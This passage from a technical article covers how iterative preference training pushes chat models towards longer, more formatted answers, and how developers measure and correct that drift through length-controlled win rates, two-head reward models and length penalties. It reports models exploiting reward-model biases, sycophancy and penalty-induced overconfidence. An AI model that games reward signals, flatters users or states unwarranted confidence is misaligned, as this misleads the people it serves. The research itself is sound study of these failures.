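Suppose the answers to each prompt have a standard deviation of 120 tokens, as in the sleep example, and each checkpoint answers every prompt once. The 95% margin on the difference between two checkpoints is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{120^2}{1000} + \frac{120^2}{1000}} \approx 10.5 \text{ tokens}$$

For the share of answers with a list, when it is near 30%, the margin is

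$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.3 \times 0.7}{1000}} \approx 4.0 \text{ percentage points}$$

The second figure is somewhat high, because it is calculated as if every prompt had the same 30% chance of a list. If half the prompts get one 60% of the time and the rest never do, the margin is 3.0 points. Sampling four answers per prompt halves both original margins, to about 5 tokens and 2 points. These margins apply to the 1,000 prompts tested. If the drift varies from prompt to prompt, it is less certain for everything that users might ask.

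The selector's push is fairly easy to measure because the winners are a subset of the candidates. In the sleep example, sampling four candidates for each of 1,000 prompts would give an estimate of 49 tokens, give or take 6. Estimates of the retained share are less precise. An estimate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 12 points, which is precise enough to distinguish it from 100% but not from 60%.

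A statistically clear change can still be too small to act on, so suppose the developer investigates any change in answer length of more than 20 tokens from the previous checkpoint. If answers grow by 10 tokens per round, no round will trigger an investigation, apart from very rare sampling errors. After six rounds, answers will be 60 tokens longer, an increase of a fifth. If the developer applied the same 20-token rule to comparisons with the original model, they would almost certainly notice the growth by the third round.

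Comparing each checkpoint with the previous one is still necessary because it shows when the style changed and reveals reversals, such as the swings in length in Wang and colleagues' self-play baseline.

### Separating better answers from longer ones

None of these measurements shows whether the change made the answers better. The usual test is to have a judge compare the new answers with a baseline's, but a judge that favors long answers will prefer the new ones simply because they have grown longer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) therefore estimates what the win rate would have been if both answers had been equally long.

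Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the choices that AlpacaEval's judge, GPT-4 Turbo, makes between a model $m$ and a baseline $b$ on each instruction $x$:

$$P(m \text{ wins on } x) = \sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi \tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

The first part, $\theta_m - \theta_b$, is the difference in general strength. In the second, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of their difference, and $\phi$ measures how much length affects the judge's preference. The tanh function levels off, so extra length counts for less once one answer is much longer than the other. The third part allows for the difficulty $\gamma_x$ of each instruction, which can affect the two models differently. After fitting, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the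 predicted probabilities over all instructions.

If two models are equally strong but the first model's answers are one standard deviation longer, then with $\phi = 0.6$ and no effect of difficulty, the length term is $0.6 \times \tanh(1) \approx 0.46$. The first model wins 61% of the time, but its length-controlled win rate is 50%.

To test the method, Dubois and colleagues asked models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. The raw win rate of GPT-4 Preview, which was also the baseline, ranged from 22.9% with the concise instruction to 64.3% with the verbose one. The length-controlled rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The remaining gap isn't necessarily an error in the correction, because the concise answers may have lost some useful content.

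They also tried to game the correction by cutting most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and leaving only the good ones of about the baseline's length. This raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9% under a simple version of the correction, because the regression attributed the bad results to the answers being short. A penalty on large values of $\phi$, which makes the regression attribute results to the model's strength first, reduced the win rate to 12.2%.

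After several rounds of drift, that penalty could leave part of the length bonus in the controlled win rate. If a checkpoint's answers are much longer than the baseline's on nearly every prompt, the length term hardly varies, and the regression has little basis for telling a length bonus from greater strength. The penalty then pushes the regression to credit strength. One precaution is to add a run in which the checkpoint is told to be brief.

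The adjustment matters least when length has not changed. In Liu and colleagues' run with a length penalty, average length stayed within 111 characters of GPT-4 Preview's in all three rounds, and the raw and controlled win rates never differed by more than 1.1 points. Without the penalty, they differed by 12 points in the final round.

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) applies a similar regression to human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two anonymous models. It adds four style features to the Bradley-Terry model: length and the numbers of headers, bold elements and lists. Each one enters as a relative difference,

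$$z = \frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}$$

which LMSYS then normalises. Answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33 on this scale, but answers of 500 and 520 tokens by only 0.02.

Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold type. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because longer answers tend to contain more lists. A feature's coefficient is therefore a poor measure of its effect unless the regression also includes the features that tend to occur with it. With all four controls, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. A developer can use the same regression internally by entering each checkpoint as a separate model.

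Arena's *Sentiment Control* later added the number of emojis and a five-level rating of tone by a Gemini model to the list of controls. In its data, "very positive" answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. In August 2025, Arena stopped applying style control by default to its search rankings because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat (*Leaderboard Changelog*, 2026). A developer whose users mostly want search or coding help therefore can't use coefficients from a chat leaderboard.

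A more direct method is to make the answers equally long before people compare them. An editor or a language model rewrites the original model's answer and the new checkpoint's answer to about 200 words each, without adding facts. Raters who don't know which model wrote which answer then choose between them, and other raters compare the unedited pair. If the new checkpoint wins 65% of the unedited comparisons and 50% of the edited ones, its advantage depended on the extra length or on something else the editing removed.

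Raters may also need help with the facts. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji gave crowd workers, experts and language models deliberately flawed answers to rate, and found a worrying bias in the ratings of answers with factual errors. Checking the facts separately and showing raters any errors would be sensible.

### When the controls remove real quality

The longer answer to the sleep question included advice on when to see a clinician. If people preferred it for that advice, a length control takes away credit the answer deserved. Rewriting the answer to 200 words can do the same if it cuts the advice. LMSYS acknowledges this problem, giving the example of a reasoning question where a worked explanation makes the answer both longer and better. Because its analysis is observational, the regression can't show how much of the association between length and votes comes from such cases.

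Dubois and colleagues can reply that their length adjustment brought AlpacaEval closer to human judgement. Its rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the improvement falls a little short of the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.07). If length had mostly been a sign of quality, adjusting for it should have reduced the agreement. But Arena's voters also favour long answers, as the LMSYS coefficients show. The better agreement therefore suggests that GPT-4 favoured length more than those voters did, but it doesn't show how much they should favour it.

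The objection is right that the controlled figure estimates which model would win at equal length, rather than which gave the more useful answer. A developer should report it next to the raw win rate and treat the gap as the part of the gain that needs explaining. If people still prefer the long answer after an editor adds the missing advice to the short one, they prefer its style. If they no longer do, they wanted the advice.

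Tests with known answers are a check that doesn't depend on anyone's taste. Over the three rounds of Liu and colleagues' length-penalised run, the controlled win rate rose from 17.7% to 50.5%, while accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 72.0% to 65.8%. *Style Outweighs Substance* reports more broadly that language-model judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

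### Why a fixed set of answers is not enough

If the measurements suggest that the reward model is causing the drift, the developer can correct it, for example by subtracting a bonus for length. The quickest test of the correction is to rescore a saved set of prompts and answers, known as an audit set, and check that length no longer predicts the score. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated from an audit set can establish that the correction worked, even if the true quality of every answer is known.

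Their proof uses a simplified model in which each answer has three standardised features, which one can read as length, confidence and quality. The reward model gives a bonus of $a$ per unit of length, and the correction removes it. Training then maximises the reward with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, starting from a reference policy in which length has a correlation of $\rho$ with confidence and $\tau$ with quality. Removing the bonus changes the trained policy's averages by

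$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}} = -\frac{\rho a}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{quality}} = -\frac{\tau a}{\beta}$$

Suppose that $a/\beta = 1$ and that the reference policy's longer answers tend to be less confident, with $\rho = -0.4$. The correction then raises average confidence by 0.4 standard deviations, although the reward model scores confidence exactly as before. Confidence rises because the old length bonus favoured long answers, which tended to be hedged.

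The two correlations determine which of four outcomes follows.

| Length and confidence in the reference policy | Length and quality in the reference policy | Result of removing the length bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated | Negative | Success: quality rises and confidence stays the same |
| Correlated | Negative | Contaminated success: quality rises, but confidence also shifts |
| Correlated | Positive | Bias substitution: quality falls and confidence shifts |
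| Uncorrelated | Positive | Overcorrection: quality falls and confidence stays the same |

Both correlations are properties of the reference policy, but the audit set can come from a different source. The audit answers, their true quality and both versions of the reward model can be the same in all four rows, in which case every score calculated from them is also the same.

The theorem applies to fixed pairs of prompts and answers. The monitoring routine keeps only the prompts fixed and collects new answers from every checkpoint, so the theorem doesn't rule it out. Length-controlled AlpacaEval and the Arena rankings also use new answers, but Lamparth and colleagues point out that neither shows whether other features have shifted.

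A second theorem shows that the true quality and relevant style features of answers from the policies trained before and after the correction are always enough to tell the four outcomes apart. Nobody knows the true quality of chat answers, so a developer has to use factual accuracy and human comparisons instead. The result also covers only the measured features. If the bias has moved to flattery and the developer tracks only length and confidence, the correction will look successful.

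Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a corrected reward model by best-of-n selection or a short reinforcement-learning run, with at least two reference policies of different origins. They recommend reporting the resulting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), along with accuracy and the usual audit score. Best-of-n takes less compute because it needs no training, but it misses any effects of the training loss. They also ask for the overall size of the rewards before and after the correction. Under a KL penalty, doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$, but it doesn't change the result of best-of-n, which uses only the ranking.

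Sycophancy is on the list partly because it correlates with answer length. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Answers that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter on average, after adjustment for the model and the post. A correction that makes a model's answers shorter could therefore also make them more sycophantic.

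They also retested a published length correction on five reward models. Across all AlpacaEval answers, it cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four newer models now favoured shorter ones, and in three of them this correlation was stronger than the one before the correction. Of 30 published works on correcting reward models or preference training, none reported enough to show that it had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere. Twelve of them found an improvement in the answers of a trained or selected policy, but did not report the other features needed to rule out such a shift.

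## Correcting the drift without creating another

A developer whose model's answers are growing longer or more heavily formatted can correct the reward model, the rule that selects training answers, or the training loss. Production teams have mostly made targeted fixes. Meta edited emojis out of Llama 3's training data, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creature words, and T-Tech penalised answers that ran past a reference length. Researchers have tested more general corrections. Most of these reduce the feature they target, but few researchers report how other features changed.

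### Correcting the reward model

The most obvious remedy is to delete the preference pairs that contain the unwanted feature. Zhang and colleagues tried this with bold type and lists, which meant discarding 57% of their pairs. The resulting reward model had almost no bias on matched pairs, but it was less accurate on RewardBench, a standard test in which a reward model picks the better of two answers.

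Their alternative keeps all the data and gives the reward model two outputs, or heads. One head, $r_A$, should measure quality, and the other, $r_D$, should absorb the preference for formatting. Training fits the sum of the two to the annotators' choices with the usual Bradley-Terry loss and adds a second loss,

$$\mathcal{L}_C = \big|\mathrm{corr}(r_A, \#_p)\big| - \mathrm{corr}(r_D, \#_p)$$

where $\#_p$ is the number of bold words or list items in each answer, and the correlations run over a training batch. The first term pushes the quality head's correlation with the count towards zero, and the second pushes the other head's correlation towards one. The developer then discards $r_D$ and scores answers with $r_A$ alone. (The paper's text names $r_D$ as the head to keep, which contradicts its own formula.)

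Suppose annotators preferred an answer about sleep partly for its headings and partly for its advice on seeing a clinician. The formatting head can model the preference for the headings, leaving the quality head to model the preference for the advice.

The method works poorly for rare features. Bold type is so rare in the training data that a batch of 128 pairs may have only two or three preferred answers that use it, and one odd example can determine the correlation. Zhang and colleagues therefore reordered the data to group the pairs that contain the feature, and skipped the second loss in batches that had none. All figures in the table are percentages, and the last four columns give accuracy in RewardBench's four categories.

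| Training | Bold version wins | List version wins | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0 | 92.5 | 98.3 | 71.4 | 83.1 | 85.1 |
| Formatted pairs deleted | 49.0 | 52.5 | 92.2 | 64.4 | 75.5 | 81.4 |
| Two heads, bold | 56.0 | – | 84.2 | 63.3 | 75.8 | 81.0 |
| Two heads, bold, reordered | 54.5 | – | 98.0 | 72.5 | 83.3 | 88.6 |
| Two heads, lists | – | 57.0 | 98.4 | 71.6 | 82.9 | 88.9 |
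| Two heads, lists, reordered | – | 54.0 | 98.4 | 72.9 | 83.6 | 89.4 |
| Two heads, both, reordered | 50.5 | 53.0 | 97.2 | 72.8 | 82.9 | 89.7 |

With reordering, the two-head model lost almost all of its measured bias with little or no drop in accuracy. The weight of the second loss still matters. Without reordering, doubling that weight for lists left the bias about the same and lowered accuracy on ordinary chat from 98.4% to 92.7%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the deletion model's lower accuracy to its smaller dataset. That is likely, but to confirm it they would have had to delete 57% of the pairs at random.

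These results cover only the reward model, because Zhang and colleagues didn't train a policy with the two-head version. An unbiased result on matched pairs doesn't guarantee a stable policy. In another experiment, they labeled pairs for DPO with a reward model trained without any formatted answers. That reward model scored the list version higher in only 51% of matched pairs, yet the trained policy still used more lists and more bold type than before.

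Zhao and colleagues developed a correction for length that doesn't assume a linear relation between length and reward. They first train an ordinary reward model, then train a small network to predict its scores from answer length alone. Next, they continue training the reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss plus a penalty on any correlation between its scores and the network's predictions. Training alternates between the two models every eight steps, so the network's predictions stay current as the reward model changes.

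They compared this with two simpler corrections: a fixed deduction per token and ODIN, the two-head method for length that Zhang and colleagues adapted. The table shows results for reward models based on Qwen2.5-7B and trained on 30,000 pairs of Anthropic's preference data. The accuracy columns separate the test pairs by whether people chose the longer or the shorter answer. Win rates are measured against the starting policy and controlled for length.

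| Reward model | Accuracy, longer chosen | Accuracy, shorter chosen | Best-of-8 tokens | Best-of-8 win rate | DPO tokens | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 148 | 68.3% | 254 | 58.6% |
| Deduction per token | 79.8% | 59.0% | 144 | 69.2% | 227 | 57.7% |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 115 | 71.4% | 244 | 58.9% |
| Fitted curve | 73.6% | 65.7% | 125 | 72.6% | 174 | 62.2% |

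The fitted curve brought the two accuracies much closer together, while overall accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. In the same experiment with Gemma2-9B, accuracy on pairs where people chose the shorter answer rose from 47.6%, worse than chance, to 66.4%. DPO answers were also about 30% shorter with either model than with the ordinary reward model.

This is better evidence than a matched-pair test because it includes new answers from selected and trained policies. But it covers only one round of training, and length was the only style feature Zhao and colleagues tracked. They also question their own target of zero correlation, since people sometimes ask for detailed answers and often prefer them for good reasons.

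### Correcting the selection

A developer who can't retrain the reward model can adjust its scores before choosing the winners. For length, the simplest adjustment is

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \alpha\,|y|$$

where $|y|$ is the answer's length. Suppose the four answers to the sleep question have 40, 120, 250 and 480 tokens, with scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. With $\alpha = 0.001$, the adjusted scores are 0.16, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.22, so the numbered list beats the longest answer. With $\alpha = 0.002$ they are 0.12, 0.06, 0 and −0.26, and the two-sentence answer wins. A penalty that is only twice as large can therefore change the winner from a moderately long answer to the shortest one.

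In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) set the length penalty $\alpha$ from the data. Their method, DICE, is a form of iterative DPO without a separate reward model. It scores an answer by how much more likely the latest policy is to write it than the previous version was, then pairs the best and worst of 16 answers to each prompt. With no penalty, the preferred answers in the first round were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. The researchers searched for the $\alpha$ that brought this difference closest to zero. At $\alpha = 0.023$, the preferred answers were on average 21 characters shorter.

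They then trained Zephyr-7B-beta, an open chat model, for one round with no penalty, with the tuned penalty and with twice that penalty. They also tried replacing half of the new pairs with pairs from the model's original preference data. Win rates are against GPT-4 Turbo.

| Penalty $\alpha$ | Original pairs | Average length (characters) | Win rate, raw | Win rate, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
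| 0 | None | 2,570 | 15.4% | 13.3% |
| 0.023 | None | 2,109 | 19.3% | 18.9% |
| 0.046 | None | 876 | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| 0 | Half | 2,600 | 19.1% | 15.9% |
| 0.023 | Half | 1,848 | 17.7% | 19.0% |
| 0.046 | Half | 1,185 | 10.8% | 14.9% |

The tuned length penalty gave the best length-controlled win rate with either mix of data. Doubling it made answers far too short and lost most of the gain. Mixing in the original pairs improved the win rate but affected answer length only when combined with a penalty, so older data alone may not stop this kind of drift.

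Chen and colleagues retune the length penalty every round because each new policy writes different candidates. Even so, training pairs balanced for length don't guarantee stable length under DPO, which can make a policy write longer answers than those it was trained on. When they ran two rounds on a Llama-3-8B model, its raw win rate went from 2.7 points below its length-controlled win rate to 3.4 points above it. This suggests its answers still grew longer relative to GPT-4 Turbo's, though the paper doesn't give their length.

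The same idea applies to rejection-sampling fine-tuning, although it has no rejected answers. The developer can choose $\alpha$ so that the winners are on average as long as all the candidates. Under the normal model, this requires $\alpha = \rho\,\sigma_r/\sigma_\ell$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between reward and length among answers to the same prompt, and $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_\ell$ are their standard deviations. This choice multiplies the gain in the winners' average reward by $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. In the sleep example, where $\rho = 0.4$, best-of-4 would raise the original reward by 0.94 standard deviations instead of 1.03, about 8% less, and the winners would no longer average 49 tokens longer than the candidates. No published experiment has tested this over several rounds of rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

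A developer can also balance the pairs that train the reward model. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, divide the pairs by whether the preferred answer is the longer one. If a share $f$ of pairs has a longer preferred answer, they sample from that group at the rate

$$\hat f = \frac{e^{f/\tau}}{e^{f/\tau} + e^{(1-f)/\tau}}$$

With $f = 0.7$ and $\tau = 1$, the split becomes 60 to 40. A larger $\tau$ moves it closer to even, while at $\tau = 0.1$ the longer answer would be preferred in 98% of the sampled pairs.

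An even split between longer and shorter preferred answers removes the advantage of always picking the longer one. But a reward model can still lower its loss by giving longer answers slightly higher scores if the preferred answers are longer on average. For example, if half of the preferred answers are 200 tokens longer than the rejected ones and the other half are 20 tokens shorter, the preferred answers are 90 tokens longer on average. DICE avoids this particular problem by matching the average lengths of preferred and rejected answers.

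The evidence for balanced sampling is limited because the study combined it with a length penalty. Removing both weakened the final policy, but so did removing the penalty alone, so it is unclear how much the balancing contributed.

### Correcting the training loss

Liu and colleagues added the length correction to DPO itself. Their loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(m + \alpha(|y_c| - |y_r|)\big)$$

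where $m$ is the expression inside $\sigma$ in the ordinary DPO loss, $y_c$ is the preferred answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. They set $\alpha$ to 0.02 per token. At the start of a round $m$ is zero, and the strength of each pair's push on the policy is proportional to one minus the value of $\sigma$. In ordinary DPO this is 0.5 for every pair. With the penalty, it is 0.12 for a pair whose preferred answer is 100 tokens longer and 0.88 for one whose preferred answer is 100 tokens shorter. The policy therefore learns about seven times as strongly from the shorter preferred answer.

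They used the penalty only in the second and third rounds.

| Version | Average length (characters) | Length-controlled win rate | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1,376 | 17.7% | 72.0% |
| Round 1, no penalty | 2,058 | 29.4% | 73.7% |
| Round 2, with penalty | 1,938 | 42.1% | 66.4% |
| Round 3, with penalty | 2,045 | 50.5% | 65.8% |

The penalised model's answers hardly changed in length after the first round, whereas answers reached about 5,600 characters in the run without a penalty. The penalised model also had a higher length-controlled win rate (50.5% against 45.5%) and MT-Bench score (7.02 against 6.41). This is the clearest demonstration that a correction can hold length steady over repeated rounds while a judge's ratings keep rising.

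Accuracy on GSM8K, a test of about 1,300 school mathematics problems, fell from 73.7% to 65.8%, which is too large a drop to be noise. Nearly all of it happened in the second round, when the penalty began. The penalty may have led the model to skip steps it needed in order to write shorter solutions. But the second round was also the first to train on the model's own answers, as the previous round used answers from the Nectar dataset. Without a GSM8K score for the unpenalised run, the effects of the two changes can't be separated.

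Results on another test, HellaSwag, suggest that the penalty wasn't the only part of training that hurt performance. HellaSwag asks a model to choose the most plausible continuation of a short text. The model's accuracy fell from 82.8% to 80.4% in the first round, before the penalty was applied, and then to 78.3% over the next two. But its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 52.5% to 57.6% over the same three rounds, so performance did not decline on every test.

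Liu and colleagues acknowledge that length is only a stand-in for verbosity, since both long and short answers can be padded or concise. They suggest training a separate model to score verbosity and using that score instead of the token count.

A length term in the loss is more like a length term in the reward than it looks. Lamparth and colleagues note that for R-DPO, an earlier method with the same kind of term, the ideal solution is the policy obtained by subtracting $\alpha|y|$ from the reward. Real training may not reach that solution, but any side effect of a length penalty in reinforcement learning is still worth checking for in a penalised DPO run.

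### A length penalty that raised confidence

Lamparth and colleagues tested for such side effects directly. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, with GRPO for 600 steps, using a recent Skywork reward model and subtracting a penalty for length:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{|y|}{100}$$

They ran the training four times each with $\lambda$ at 0, 4 and 8. The table compares the runs with no penalty ($\lambda = 0$) to those with the strongest penalty ($\lambda = 8$).

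| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of confidence | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, but the model also became more confident, and its confidence became a less reliable guide to whether an answer was right. It also answered far fewer of TriviaQA's open-ended factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, did not change, so a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed the damage. The researchers found no significant change in sycophancy.

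In the runs without a length penalty, confidence, AUROC and TriviaQA accuracy all stayed at the original model's level, so the changes came from the penalty, not from GRPO itself. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging because hedging takes extra words. An opening such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" has about a dozen tokens and would lower the reward by roughly one point at $\lambda = 8$.

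That may explain the rise in confidence, but it doesn't obviously explain a 15-point loss of accuracy. Shorter answers may give the model less room to reason before it states a fact, or the penalty may have been too strong. Lamparth and colleagues used fixed values of $\lambda$ instead of estimating how much the reward model favoured length, so the experiment doesn't show that a carefully tuned penalty would do the same harm. It also used GRPO on one small model, and nobody has repeated it with rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

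### How removing one bias strengthens another

Best-of-n can increase the shift in confidence even when confidence has nothing to do with length. Suppose the reward has a correlation of 0.4 with length and 0.3 with confidence among answers to the same prompt, and the two features are uncorrelated. In standardised units, the reward is

$$r = 0.4\,L + 0.3\,C + \varepsilon$$

where $L$ is length, $C$ is confidence and $\varepsilon$ is everything else, including quality. The variance of $r$ is 1. Removing the length term reduces it by $0.4^2$ to 0.84, so confidence now accounts for a larger share of the remaining differences. Its correlation with the reward becomes

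$$\frac{0.3}{\sqrt{0.84}} \approx 0.33$$

When length no longer affects how answers are ranked, the other influences on the reward have more effect on which answer wins. The side effect is small: best-of-4 raises average confidence by 0.34 standard deviations instead of 0.31. The effect of every other influence, including quality, grows by the same proportion, so the correction may still be worthwhile.

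The change is much larger if long answers tend to contain more hedges. The next table uses the same reward weights and adds a case where length and confidence have a correlation of −0.4. The standard deviation of length is 120 tokens, as in the sleep example.

| Length and confidence | Correction | Length shift (tokens) | Confidence shift (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated | None | +49 | 0.31 |
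| Uncorrelated | Length term removed | 0 | 0.34 |
| Correlation of −0.4 | None | +36 | 0.15 |
| Correlation of −0.4 | Length term removed | −16 | 0.34 |
| Correlation of −0.4 | Penalty tuned to keep length constant | 0 | 0.29 |

In the correlated case, removing the bonus for long, hedged answers more than doubles the shift in confidence, from 0.15 to 0.34 standard deviations. Answers also become shorter because confident answers tend to be short, even though the corrected reward has no length term. Tuning the penalty until the winning answers are as long as the candidates removes less of the length bonus and so does less harm, but confidence still rises almost twice as fast as before the correction.

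Corrections to a reward model's training can have similar side effects. OffsetBias, one of the scorers in the matched-pair tests by Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, is a version of FsfairX that its developers fine-tuned on data meant to reduce several biases. It had a weaker preference for bold type than FsfairX but a stronger one for lists. The developers had not targeted formatting, so the new data probably strengthened the preference for lists by accident.

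### Published corrections under best-of-n

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two published corrections by applying them to five reward models and selecting answers with best-of-n. One estimates a smooth curve of reward against length across a set of answers and subtracts it from the scores. The other, from Fein and colleagues, finds a direction in the reward model's internal representation that tracks the unwanted feature and removes that direction.

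On AlpacaEval, subtracting the curve left the four newer reward models favouring shorter answers to the same prompt. On GSM8K, it left all five models favouring longer solutions to the same problem, and the link between length and reward strengthened in the four newer ones. The same correction could therefore push a policy towards shorter chat answers and longer mathematical ones.

A likely reason is that the curve mixes differences between prompts with differences between answers to the same prompt. In chat, questions that need long answers may also often get high scores. The curve then overstates the effect of length on reward, and subtracting it penalises long answers too heavily. In mathematics, hard problems may have long solutions and low scores. The curve would then slope downwards, and subtracting it would give longer solutions a bonus. Comparing each answer only with others to the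 same prompt would avoid both errors.

The effects on quality were mixed. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval fell below its uncorrected level in two combinations of reward model and benchmark and rose above it in two others. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 3.6 points in one case. Fein and colleagues' correction did better, improving results with four of the five reward models. Lamparth and Fein worked on both papers, so an independent test of that correction would be useful.

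Their survey of 30 published works found a loss of quality in at least one setting for five of them, and two of those losses were discovered only in these re-tests. None of the 30 measured the confidence of a trained or selected policy, even though a length correction can easily change it, so the surveyed corrections may have had the same side effect as the GRPO penalty without anyone noticing.

### Choosing a correction

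For rejection-sampling fine-tuning with a reward model that favours length, a length penalty at selection is usually the best place to start. It needs no retraining, and the developer can see how it changes the winners before training on them. The developer should set the penalty by comparing answers to the same prompt, and retune it every round. If some of the extra length makes the answers better, the developer can let the winners be somewhat longer than the average candidate.

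The same approach works for formatting if the developer subtracts a term for the number of list items or bold passages. But a single penalty applies equally to the sleep question and the boiling point of water. When the right length or amount of formatting depends heavily on the prompt, a reference answer for each prompt gives a better target, as in T-Tech's length-ratio penalty. The developer then has to make sure the model writing the references doesn't have the same habit.

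Correcting the reward model makes more sense when several training runs will use it or when the developer has to retrain it anyway. The two-head method suits common features such as lists, and a fitted curve suits length. Deleting pairs is reasonable for a feature as rare as bold type in UltraFeedback, where it would remove only a small share of the data. But deletion leaves the reward model with no examples of the feature, so a few biased pairs added later can have a large effect.

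If the winning answers are no longer than the other candidates but the trained model's answers still get longer, the reward model is probably not the cause. In a DPO pipeline, the developer can add a length term like Liu and colleagues' or a supervised fine-tuning term on the preferred answers. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the developer can next check any other data in the training mix. For a verbal tic such as the goblins, the direct remedy is to remove the reward that favours it and filter the affected answers out of the data, since a general penalty on length or formatting would not target it.

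Overconfidence is harder to correct, because the developer has to reduce it without rewarding hedging on correct answers. None of the corrections tested here targets it. A developer who already penalises length can try a weaker penalty and check whether stated confidence moves back towards accuracy. In Lamparth and colleagues' experiment, the strongest penalty cut 34 tokens per answer but lowered factual accuracy by 15 points, a trade-off that a chat service would rarely accept.
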